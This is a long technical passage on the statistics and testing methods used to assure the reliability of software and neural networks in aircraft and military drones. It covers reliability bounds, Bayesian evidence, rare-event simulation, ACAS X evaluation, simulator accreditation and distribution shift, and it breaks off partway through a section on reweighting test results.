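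Littlewood and Strigini did not think 10⁻⁹ an unreasonable target. They cite an estimate that it allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They concluded that even if designers reached the target, nobody would know it until the product had been in service for a very long time.

An early version of DO-178 already omitted any numerical requirement for software errors, explaining that the available methods did not give results that deserved enough confidence. Defenders of the standards have since used the 1993 argument to claim that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, regulators are right to judge the development work instead. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, disagreed, writing that good practice does not guarantee an ultra-reliable product and that after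 twenty years there was still little hard evidence of how much it improves the chance of producing one.

They also corrected a common belief that they had set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what testing can show. The limit changes with the system, the evidence and the money available. Faster computers had already made very long simulated tests feasible, although the main doubt about such tests is whether the simulator and the test oracle are right.

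### Can earlier evidence shorten the test?

If testing alone is too slow, assessors can start from what they already believe about the system, for example from the developer's record. Suppose a development method has produced n successful systems and no unsuccessful ones, and nothing else is known about it. Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next system succeeds at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), assuming that it resembles the old ones. Ten successes out of ten give a probability of only 92%.

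Bayesian inference combines such beliefs with test results, but it usually requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify one, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's details. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some engineering goal. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method finds the one that leads to the lowest confidence after the test.

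Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, derived the result for self-driving cars. Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the goal ε, and p the less demanding rate that the assessor wants to claim. After n clean miles, the confidence in p is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This formula assumes the worst case, in which the system either only just meets the goal or only just fails the claim, so the two possibilities are hard to tell apart by testing.

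In their example, the claim is that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the goal is for it to be a hundred times safer. The classical zero-failure calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. With the Bayesian formula, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the car meets the goal needs 69 million, and one who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million. Using the same formula, a drone maker who is 90% confident of a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour could demonstrate 10⁻⁵ in about 83,000 failure-free hours instead of 300,000. Demonstrating 10⁻⁹ would still require 830 million hours, even with 90% confidence in 10⁻¹⁰.

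A strong prior can also backfire. For a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles and 90% prior confidence in the goal, the formula requires about 186 million miles if nobody dies. Zhao and colleagues calculate that one death raises this to 3.88 billion miles. The method has to allow for every prior that fits the assessor's statement. Some of these assign the 90% probability to the car being nearly perfect, and a death is strong evidence against that.

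The result depends on how well the initial 90% confidence is supported. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence in the goal needs no tests to claim 95% confidence, so the method can produce a high figure from an unsupported opinion. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can build without machine learning and verify by conventional means. A learned detector alone provides much weaker support for a prior, because engineers cannot inspect its design in the way that justifies trust in ordinary software.

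The method's results also depend on the quality of the test records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) showed that logs which record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. For the drone, a log would have to distinguish a missed car from a false alarm that only sends the drone to another field. To account for tests that are not independent, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) added a second unknown, the probability that one failure directly follows another.

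### Do redundant models fail independently?

Engineers protect aircraft against broken hardware by fitting several copies of a component. They can apply the same idea to software by having separate teams write versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs, and the vote goes wrong only if at least two fail together. If the failures are independent, the vote goes wrong with a probability of about 3 × (10⁻⁶)² per run, or 3 in a trillion. At one run per second, the system would fail with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ in an hour, although testers had to establish a failure rate of only 10⁻⁶ per run for each version.

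Butler and Finelli calculate that, unless the versions are assumed to fail independently, the probability of failure in that hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. A test of reasonable length cannot confirm independence at these rates. For example, if each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000, a year of testing will most likely show no joint failure. An analyst who then assumed independence would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is over 300 times too low.

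In the best-known experiment on joint failures, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on average 7 times in 10,000, and their failures coincided so often that Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. Other experiments had similar results, though Littlewood and Strigini note that several versions together were still more reliable than one.

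Even if the teams don't copy one another's mistakes, their systems can fail together more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are harder for every system. Suppose two vehicle detectors each miss 10% of vehicles. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same vehicle 1% of the time. Now suppose that 80% of vehicles are easy and each detector misses 2.5% of them, while 20% are under trees and each detector misses 40% of those. Each detector still misses 10% overall. But even if the detectors err independently within each group, both miss the same vehicle in 0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.4², or 3.25%, of cases. Two networks trained on the same pictures will probably do worse still, because any gaps in the pictures affect both. Adding a thermal camera to an ordinary one helps more than adding a second network, provided the two cameras tend to miss different vehicles.

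At this level, testers can directly measure how often both detectors miss. A few hundred trials are enough to detect a joint failure rate of 3%, but a rate of 10⁻⁹ would again require an impractical number of trials.

Redundancy helps more when it lowers the reliability that the learned part needs. If the drone has to make an emergency landing once in 10,000 flight hours, and the limit for hitting someone is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the landing function may fail in one emergency out of 1,000. Showing this takes 2,995 clean trials, a practical number. The calculation again depends on independence, but a storm could both force the landing and blind the camera, so testers would have to draw their trials from the conditions in which emergencies occur. In guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cite, British nuclear regulators similarly told designers never to assume a failure probability lower than 10⁻⁴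 per demand for safety-critical software, which forces designers to add separate protection.

### Fleet experience

Airliners eventually fly enough hours to provide evidence about very rare failures. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) reports more than 62 million flights for the Airbus A320 series, compared with perhaps 1,000 test flights before an aircraft is certified. It argues that regulators initially need confidence only in a type's first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying, rather than in its whole lifetime. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

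This works only if the observer has some prior confidence that the software has no dangerous faults. Without any, 1,000 clean flights give 95% confidence in only 52 more, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. If the observer is 90% sure at the start that the software has no such faults, the same 1,000 flights support about 3,000 more, whatever the failure rate would be if it did have them. If those flights are also clean, the total of 4,000 supports another 12,000. About eight such stages lead from 1,000 flights to the A320's total.

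The argument describes well how confidence grows, but early passengers are still exposed to whatever the tests missed. It also requires a fleet large enough for the target failure rate. One hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each can support a claim of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour after one year without a failure. Ten thousand such aircraft would need a century without a failure to support a claim of 10⁻⁹, and few military drones will ever fly that much.

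### Generalisation bounds

Machine-learning theory has its own way of guaranteeing performance on new data. A generalisation bound is a limit on how much worse a model's true error rate can be than its error rate on a sample, with a stated confidence. The simplest one comes from Hoeffding's inequality and applies to held-out data, such as an independent test set. For n independent results, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the observed one by d or more is at most e^(−2nd²). Setting this equal to α gives:

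n = ln(1/α) ÷ (2d²)

Testers need about 1.5 million labelled samples to be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 0.001 above the observed rate. They need 1.84 million to be 95% confident that the true rate is within 0.001 of the observed rate in either direction.

These figures are far larger than the 2,995 error-free trials needed to show an error rate below 0.001, because Hoeffding's inequality must hold for any error rate, including rates near 50%, where test results vary the most. For a model that errs about 1% of the time, an ordinary binomial calculation gives a sample size of only about 27,000 for the same margin of 0.001. Hoeffding's bound is more useful for scores that allow partial credit, such as how well a box overlaps a vehicle, because it holds for any score between 0 and 1.

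Held-out data are expensive, so theorists have also tried to derive guarantees from the training data alone. The difficulty is that training selects the model because it does well on those data. A classical remedy is to make the bound hold for every model that training could have produced. If there are M of them:

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(ln M + ln(1/α)) ÷ 2n]

A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln M is about 22 million. With 100,000 training pictures, the square root is about 10.5, so the bound guarantees only an error rate below 1,050%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the added term to ten percentage points would take over a billion pictures.

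More refined bounds account for how the network was trained or how large its weights are. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, which Airbus Protect and two partners produced in 2024, tried several of them on models for collision avoidance, damage inspection and the transcription of air traffic control speech. The bounds gave precise limits on the gap between test and true performance for moderately sized networks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. The project also warned that for some measures based on the size of the weights, a better value goes with worse performance on new data. It recommended adding hypothesis tests, simulation and an analysis of the errors themselves, because a model with 95% accuracy may make its errors where they do the most harm.

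### How the EASA–Daedalean studies used them

Regulators first examined these guarantees in detail with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft. Its first joint study with EASA, completed in 2020, used a camera system that guides landings. The second, completed in 2021, used one that detects other aircraft. The first study proposed a W-shaped development process, in which engineers verify the trained model against its requirements, then verify it again after installing it on the aircraft's computer. EASA (2021) concluded from the first study that using neural networks in safety-critical applications was feasible.

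In this process, a generalisation guarantee is one input to the safety assessment. Engineers evaluate the finished model on test data, establish what error rate they can guarantee on unseen data, and pass on that figure with the known failure cases. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the public version of the second study, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) require the inputs in flight to come from the same distribution as the test data, so the aircraft needs a runtime monitor to recognise unfamiliar ones. They also require the guarantee to hold after the model is transferred to the aircraft's computer, because engineers may have simplified the model to make it run faster there.

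Developers must also control how often they use the test set. If they try 20 models on it and keep the best, a Hoeffding bound has to hold for all 20 at once, which replaces ln(1/α) with ln(20/α). The required sample for a margin of 0.001 then doubles, from 1.5 million to 3 million. The formula assumes the 20 models were fixed in advance, so it no longer applies if developers adjust each model after seeing the previous result.

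A third study, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), this time with the FAA, applied the process to a landing system in flight. It derived guarantees from the mean and variance of the network's errors. It also measured how long errors persist across frames. Persistence matters because the system combines many frames into one position estimate, which largely cancels out random errors but not errors that last for several seconds.

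In March 2021 the system flew eighteen approaches in Florida. Balduzzi and colleagues report that it performed well and that they understood the failures. But even eighteen flawless approaches would show only that the failure rate is below about 15% per approach. The flights showed that the system could work, but the argument for a low failure rate has to depend on the larger image datasets and the conditions attached to them.

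### Hours flown by an earlier version

All of these calculations assume one fixed system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a repair might introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault could be. Before assessors can trust the repaired version as much as the old one, they need confidence that it has no new faults, and the only direct way to get that confidence is a long run without failures. The effects of retraining a network are even harder to bound than those of repairing one line of code.

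Discarding the old record altogether would also be wasteful if the new version is probably better. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of it assessors may keep. In their example, version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim about human drivers. The requirement for version B depends on how sure the assessors are that it is no worse:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles for B |
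|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of one in a hundred requires 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, B needs far more miles than A did, even with A's record as evidence, because the assessors were 90% confident that A met its engineering goal but believe only that B is probably no worse than A.

More miles for A can even make matters worse. The assessors think it possible that A is almost perfect and B is not. A very long clean record makes it more likely that A is almost perfect, and so makes this combination more likely too.

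The same question arises when the environment changes but the software does not. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through a winter and now faces a summer with fewer dangerous situations. In its example, assessors were 90% confident that summer was no worse, yet 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less. The paper leaves the combination of a new environment and new software for later work.

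These results mean that frequent updates limit the safety claims a military developer can support with flying hours. Suppose 100 drones each fly 250 hours a month and the developer retrains the detector every month. Each version then collects at most 25,000 hours, enough to support a claim of no more than about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour if none occur. To support a claim of 10⁻⁵ from flying hours alone, the developer would have to leave the detector unchanged for a year.

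## Can simulation find and count rare failures?

A simulator can run thousands of landings at once, so testers can test each new version of the drone's landing function in far more trials than a fleet could fly in a month. But serious failures may be so rare that even a fast simulator seldom produces one, and the accuracy of any failure rate it gives depends on how well it models the real world.

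### Why plain random simulation is slow

In the simplest method, Monte Carlo simulation, testers draw conditions at random from the mission profile, simulate each case and count the failures. If the true failure probability is p and they run n independent simulations, the standard error of their estimate, as a fraction of p, is:

relative error = √[(1 − p) ÷ (np)]

*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) uses this formula to show why engineers need faster methods. For small p, a relative error of 10% takes about 100 ÷ p runs, or 100 million for a failure that happens once in a million landings. About two in three estimates will fall within 10% of the true value. Getting 95% of estimates that close takes 384 million runs. Three million runs without a failure would be enough to show that the rate is below one in a million, but testers could not tell from them whether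 it was one in ten million or one in a billion.

At one second per run, 100 million runs take more than three years on one processor, or 28 hours on 1,000. That is practical for a simple model of two aircraft, but a simulator that renders video for a neural network may be much slower. An advantage of plain simulation is that its error does not depend on how many conditions vary. Zuev notes that engineers often use it to check the results of faster methods.

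### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use and then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Let f(x) be the frequency of condition x in the mission profile and g(x) its frequency in the simulation, known as the proposal distribution. The weight, or likelihood ratio, is L(x) = f(x) ÷ g(x), and the estimate from n runs is:

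estimated failure probability = (sum of L(x) over the runs that fail) ÷ n

If testers simulate a condition 500 times as often as it occurs in operation, they give each result a weight of 1/500. This makes the estimate right on average, as long as the proposal distribution can produce every condition in which the system can fail.

Suppose one landing in 1,000 takes place in fog, and the landing function fails in one foggy landing in 1,000 and never otherwise. Its failure probability is then one in a million. If testers simulate fog in half of their runs, each failure in fog has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. In 200,000 runs they can expect 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.002 ÷ 200,000, or one in a million. The relative error is about 10%. Testers would need 100 million runs to achieve the same error if they simulated fog only as often as it occurs in real landings.

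Now suppose the function has another weakness that nobody knows about. Low sun on wet ground also occurs in one landing in 1,000, and the function fails in one of every 250 landings under those conditions. The true failure probability is now five in a million. The same 200,000 runs include only about 100 landings with low sun on wet ground and, on average, 0.4 failures from this cause. About two times in three, no such failure appears, and the testers report a failure probability of one in a million, a fifth of the true value, with an apparent error of 10%. If one such failure appears, it has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to 11 in a million.

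Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that this kind of error can go unnoticed. In their example, a single input follows a standard normal distribution, the system fails at both extremes, and testers centre the proposal on only one. If the system fails above 4 or below −3.6, for instance, the true failure probability is about 19 in 100,000. A proposal centred on 4 almost never produces a value below −3.6, so the estimate settles near 3 in 100,000, and testers cannot detect the error from the spread of the results.

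The remedy is to find the most likely failure in each separate failure region and centre part of the proposal distribution on each, but testers then need to know where the regions are. Arief and colleagues train a classifier on early runs to draw a deliberately wide boundary around the failures, and estimate only an upper bound on the failure probability. Their guarantee requires that increasing the inputs never turns a failure into a success, a strong assumption for a learned detector, which may fail only at middle heights.

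Long encounters cause a further problem, because the weight of a run is the product of its steps' weights. If the proposal makes each step's disturbance 20% too likely, the weight after 50 steps is about 1/9,100, while other runs may have very large weights and dominate the estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports that existing methods do not scale to long sequences with many possible states. It instead uses a proposal distribution that changes with the state of the encounter. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs fewer runs of the full simulator because a surrogate model predicts where failures lie.

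### Splitting a rare event into stages

Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common. Au and Beck developed it to estimate the risk that earthquakes pose to buildings and bridges. Zuev introduces the method with coin flips. Twenty heads in a row is a one-in-a-million event, but each further head has a probability of one half.

The method needs a number that measures how close each run came to failure. For the landing function, this could be the distance between the drone and the nearest obstacle:

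1. Testers simulate 1,000 landings from the mission profile and rank them by this distance.
2. They set a threshold that the closest 100 landings fall below. The probability of a landing this close is about 0.1.
3. They make small random changes to the conditions of those 100 landings and simulate the results, keeping only changes that leave the landing below the threshold. A further acceptance rule keeps likely conditions more common than unlikely ones. They continue until they have 1,000 landings again.
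4. They rank the new landings, set a stricter threshold and repeat until a large enough share of the landings end in a collision.

Six stages, each with a probability of 0.1, give an overall probability of one in a million. Each stage after the first reuses 100 landings, so the total is 5,500 runs. The relative error is at least 23%, and larger in practice because the altered landings resemble one another. Reducing the error to 10% would take at least 30,000 runs, still far fewer than 100 million.

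Subset simulation can also underestimate the probability of failure. Arief and colleagues warn that it depends on the altered runs spreading well through the region of interest. Suppose fog gradually reduces the distance to obstacles, while low sun makes the function miss a car in landings that otherwise look safe. The closest 100 landings may all be foggy, so the later stages may never reach the failures that low sun causes.

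### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. Most systems will fail if conditions are bad enough, so engineers need to know which failures are plausible. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step of a simulated encounter between aircraft, the program chooses disturbances, such as a pilot's turn or climb, and its score has three parts:

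- a reward if the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision;
- a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft if it does not;
- the logarithm of each disturbance's likelihood, which is lower for less likely disturbances.

Adding the logarithms of likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so among the paths that end in a near collision, the most likely one gets the highest score. The distance penalty guides the search before the program has found any failures. The program builds a tree of possible choices and concentrates on the promising branches while still trying others. It only needs to control the simulator's random numbers, so it can test a system without access to its internal workings.

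The program is designed to cause failures, so the share of searches that end in failure is not a failure rate. A search that finds no failures does not prove that the system is safe either.

| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random simulation | Failure rate | Needs very many runs |
| Importance sampling | Failure rate | Falsely low if the proposal neglects a type of failure |
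| Subset simulation | Failure rate | Falsely low if early stages lose a type of failure |
| Adaptive stress testing | Likely failure cases | Gives no rate and may miss failures |
| Stress tests designed by hand | Failure cases | Gives no rate and covers only cases the designers thought of |

The methods work best together. For example, if stress testing had found the landing function's weakness in low sun, testers could have made low sun more likely in the proposal distribution.

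### Tuning and testing ACAS X

The ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems shows how developers combine these methods. Its predecessor, TCAS, uses many hand-written rules to advise airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X instead looks up the situation in a large table that scores each possible manoeuvre, and recommends the one with the best score.

Developers calculate the table by working backwards in time from possible collisions. They assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing an alert or reversing an earlier one. They optimise over a statistical model of how pilots and aircraft behave instead of writing the entries by hand, but the result is still a table, not a neural network.

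To test it, developers used encounter models based on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of each model samples the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and another updates them step by step. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes 15 months of tuning, in which developers alternated between evaluating the logic in simulation and adjusting it.

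Lee and colleagues give results for one development version on three sets of simulated encounters:

| Number of encounters | Near collisions per 10,000, TCAS | Near collisions per 10,000, ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

In another set, of 293,101 encounters, ACAS X issued about half as many alerts as TCAS. The largest set in the table produced about 27,000 near collisions with ACAS X, so the random error in that rate is below 1%. But the reduction ranges from 17% to 54% across the sets, so the choice of encounters affects the result far more than random error does. These simulations also begin with two aircraft near each other. To convert the results into a risk per flight hour, analysts need to know how often such encounters occur.

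Lee and colleagues then ran adaptive stress tests on prototypes of ACAS X. They found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. Random simulation found none in the two-aircraft case in the same computing time. In one failure, the aircraft passed through the same altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an alert. The pilot's aircraft was by then below the other, so climbing as instructed took it towards the other aircraft.

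A more serious weakness appeared in encounters between three aircraft. The systems coordinate in pairs, so an aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally that aircraft stays level and the others fly around it, but in some searches all three received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of this rare problem and were working on it.

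The researchers also searched 2,700 starting situations for cases in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, keeping the ten highest-scoring paths from each situation. They found 28 such near collisions, which came from 10 starting situations. The reverse search found 39 in which only TCAS failed, from 22 starting situations. These counts are weak evidence of relative safety because many of the near collisions shared a starting situation. The simulations also assumed noiseless sensors and pilots who obeyed every alert after a fixed delay.

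Developers also flight-tested ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, in 279 scripted encounters, partly to correct and validate the simulator. Airline pilots later flew with the system for nine months across the United States. Those flights showed that the alert logic and tracking software needed changes. The standards body RTCA had accepted ACAS X as a successor to TCAS in September 2018.

### The neural-network version

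ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also recommend turns, and its tables for turns take up several gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate an early version of the tables, cutting the storage needed by a factor of about 1,000. They reported in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) that the networks performed as well as the original table in simulation.

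*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) later compared five of the networks with the tables at every relevant point. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of cases where the table recommended no manoeuvre, but in only 57% to 70% of cases where it recommended a turn.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. They worked backwards from near collisions, one second at a time, looking for paths that began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with the system's commands and an intruder flying straight at constant speed, they found cases in which the networks guided the drone into a near collision.

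These findings are compatible with the developers' result. A simulation weights encounters by how often they occur, whereas Boniol and colleagues gave every table entry equal weight. They also counted a weak left turn in place of a strong one as a disagreement. Bak and Tran showed that near collisions were possible, but not how often they would happen. The networks could therefore perform well on average and still fail in encounters that the simulations rarely or never produced.

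One remedy is to keep the exact table for regions where the networks are unreliable, though this uses some of the memory the networks save. Boniol and colleagues instead compress the table's decisions into a diagram that reproduces them exactly, so there is no approximation error to test for.

### Checking a simulator against live trials

Running more simulations reduces random error but not errors in the simulator. If fog is three times as common as the simulator assumes, the estimated rate of fog-related failures will be a third of the true rate, however many runs the testers make.

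Testers cannot confirm a one-in-a-million failure rate through flight tests, but they can check the parts of the simulator used to estimate it, such as its models of sensor noise, pilot delays and climb rates. Safety limits these checks. For example, the scripted ACAS X flights used only encounters in which the aircraft could stay safely apart, so they could not directly validate the simulator in near collisions, where accuracy matters most.

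For more common outcomes, testers can recreate live flights in the simulator and use the differences between the live and simulated results to correct the simulator's estimates. Suppose a detector finds 90% of vehicles in 10,000 simulated encounters. In 100 live encounters it finds 78 vehicles, and in simulated copies of the same encounters it finds 88. Subtracting this ten-point difference from the original 90% gives a corrected estimate of 80%.

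How much the corrected estimate improves on the live flights alone depends on how often the simulator predicts the same individual hits and misses. The live flights alone have a margin of error of about 8 points. If the live and simulated results disagree in 12 of the 100 encounters, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 6.5 points. If they disagree in 18, the margin is again about 8, so the simulation adds almost no precision.

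### US rules on accrediting models

In the US Department of Defense (DoD), accreditation is an official decision that a model is acceptable for a particular use. DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) makes the agency that runs an operational test responsible for accrediting the models used in it. The agency must set acceptance criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate. For programmes under the Director's oversight, it must normally accredit a model before the runs that count as evidence.

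Several of the manual's requirements address the problems described above:

- Testers must compare the model with live data from matching conditions, and justify the amount of data statistically.
- They may not validate a model with data used to create, fit or train it.
- They must estimate both random and systematic uncertainty.
- They should collect live data in a way that keeps extrapolation to a minimum. Where no live data exist, they must discuss the results in light of that limitation, and the agency may be unable to accredit the model for those conditions.

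Because of the ban on reusing data, testers who have used the 100 live encounters in the example above to adjust the simulator's results need new ones to check the adjustment. The manual does allow extrapolation from physical laws or other well-established knowledge, if testers understand the model's limits and quantify the uncertainty. This allowance suits a model of a falling bomb better than a model of how a neural network responds to snow.

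### The gap between rendered and real images

A simulator for the vehicle detector must produce images as well as flight paths. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) describes a "synthetic-to-real gap", in which models trained on synthetic images often perform much worse on real ones. The causes include differences in sensors, backgrounds and the appearance of objects. *LAA3D* (2025) compared simulated and real images of low-flying aircraft and found that the real images had stronger and more varied noise, sharper edges and finer textures.

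Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, measured the gap between synthetic and real images for the military task of detecting small drones from the ground with a thermal camera. They generated 20,000 synthetic images containing 29,945 drones, and tested detectors on 3,000 real images. Within the outline of a drone, one measure of sharp brightness changes was more than four times as high in the real images. Real drones heat unevenly, while the synthetic ones were much more uniform.

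For two of the three types of detector, training on only 100 real images worked better than training on the synthetic images alone. Starting with synthetic images and then adding the 100 real ones worked better still. The best detector trained on these two sets alone scored 0.713 out of 1 on a measure that combines detection, precision and how well the boxes fit. One older detector improved from 0.012 with real images alone to 0.352 with both. The researchers did not repeat the training runs, so small differences between detectors may be due to chance.

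This experiment shows that synthetic images can be useful for training but are a poor replacement for real ones. It doesn't measure how far a synthetic test would misstate a detector's score, because it didn't test the same detector on matched real and synthetic scenes. The synthetic score could be too high, because cleaner images may make drones easier to find, or too low, because the synthetic backgrounds were more varied than the real thermal ones, which may make drones harder to find.

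### Mixing live and virtual testing

Testers can reduce the gap by simulating only what they cannot provide on a range. In a live, virtual and constructive test, some people operate real equipment, others operate simulators, and a computer controls the remaining forces. A crew might fly the reconnaissance drone over real woodland while a computer inserts enemy trucks into its video. DoD allows accredited models to represent unavailable threats, additional forces, and scenarios too large or dangerous to stage. It also requires accreditation for these mixed environments.

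Combining accredited models can introduce new errors. If one program moves the trucks as if on dry ground while another draws them in mud, the trucks may move too fast for the scene. DoD's manual therefore requires programmes to check that different assumptions in linked models do not produce inconsistent results across the whole system.

A detector may also respond to artefacts in the inserted images, such as unusually clean edges around a truck. To check for this, testers can park some real trucks on the range, insert copies at similar distances and under similar cover, and compare the detection rates. If the detector finds 95% of the copies but only 80% of the real trucks, testers should not use the copies to estimate its detection probability. The copies may still be good enough to test how quickly the crew reports a detection.

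## What is a test score worth when the field differs from the test?

Even a test with real trucks on a test range measures performance only on the pictures in that test, and the drone will take different pictures in the field. This difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. How well a test score predicts performance in the field depends on what has changed.

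### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x be a picture and y its right answer, such as "vehicle" or "no vehicle". The distribution p(x) describes how often each kind of picture occurs, and p(y) how common each answer is. The conditional distribution p(y|x) gives the probability of each answer for a given picture, and p(x|y) describes what the pictures with a given answer look like. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 review, separates shifts by which of these changes:

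| Kind of shift | What changes | Military example | Aviation example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), while p(y\|x) stays the same | The drone moves from summer fields to snow | A runway detector tested by day guides landings at night |
| Label shift | p(y), while p(x\|y) stays the same | The unit moves from a busy supply route to a quiet border | Half the engine parts in the test have cracks, but only one in 200 in the fleet does |
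| Concept shift | p(y\|x) | The enemy starts to move troops in civilian pickups, so a pickup may now be a target | A regulator widens the minimum distance between aircraft, so an encounter that used to be acceptable now needs an alert |

A frozen detector gives the same output for the same picture in the field as in the test. Under covariate shift, its score changes because the mix of pictures is different. Under concept shift, the correct output for a picture can change, so an output that was right in the test may be wrong in the field.

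Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, scored runway detectors on the same pictures under two definitions of which runways count. The strict definition included only runways that the aircraft was properly placed to approach. The wider one added runways just outside those limits. A detector trained on the strict definition scored 0.70 out of 1 under that definition and 0.65 under the wider one. A detector trained on the wider definition scored 0.63 under the strict definition and 0.69 under the wider one.

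*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of dataset shift, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the right answer for a given input. Old test results contain no information about the new answers, so somebody has to label new examples.

### When vehicles become rare

Suppose the detector flags 90% of images that contain a vehicle and 5% of empty ones. If half the images contain a vehicle, 45% of all images are correct detections and 2.5% are false alarms:

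precision = 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.025) ≈ 95%

If only one image in a hundred contains a vehicle, correct detections make up 0.9% of all images and false alarms 4.95%:

precision = 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495) ≈ 15%

To get back to 95% precision while still finding 90% of vehicles, the detector would have to flag only about one empty image in 2,100 instead of one in 20. Testers who expect label shift should therefore report the detection probability and the false-alarm rate separately, because the shift changes precision but not these two rates.

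These two rates also let analysts estimate how common vehicles are without labelling any field images. If the detector flags a share s of them:

share with a vehicle = (s − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05)

If the detector flags 5.85% of images, for example, the estimate is 1%. But the formula assumes pure label shift. If the new region has more boulders and the detector's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 6%, it will flag 6.84% of images, and the estimate will be 2.2%, more than twice the true share.

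Analysts may be unable to tell from unlabelled field images whether label shift or covariate shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two. An increase in flagged images could mean more vehicles or more boulders, so people have to inspect a sample of the flagged images.

A class may also be missing from the test. The 2025 review points out that data on some classes is too expensive, dangerous or rare to collect. If the test contained no mobile missile launchers, nobody can calculate how often the detector finds them from the test results.

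### Reweighting test results for a new field

Testers can reuse old results by giving more weight to pictures that are more common in the field than in the test. Let p(x) be the density of pictures in the test and q(x) their density in the field. The weight is the density ratio:

r(x) = q(x) ÷ p(x)

*Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) sets out the identity behind the method, which it credits to Shimodaira (2000). For a detector's errors, it becomes:

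field error rate = average over test cases of r(x) × error

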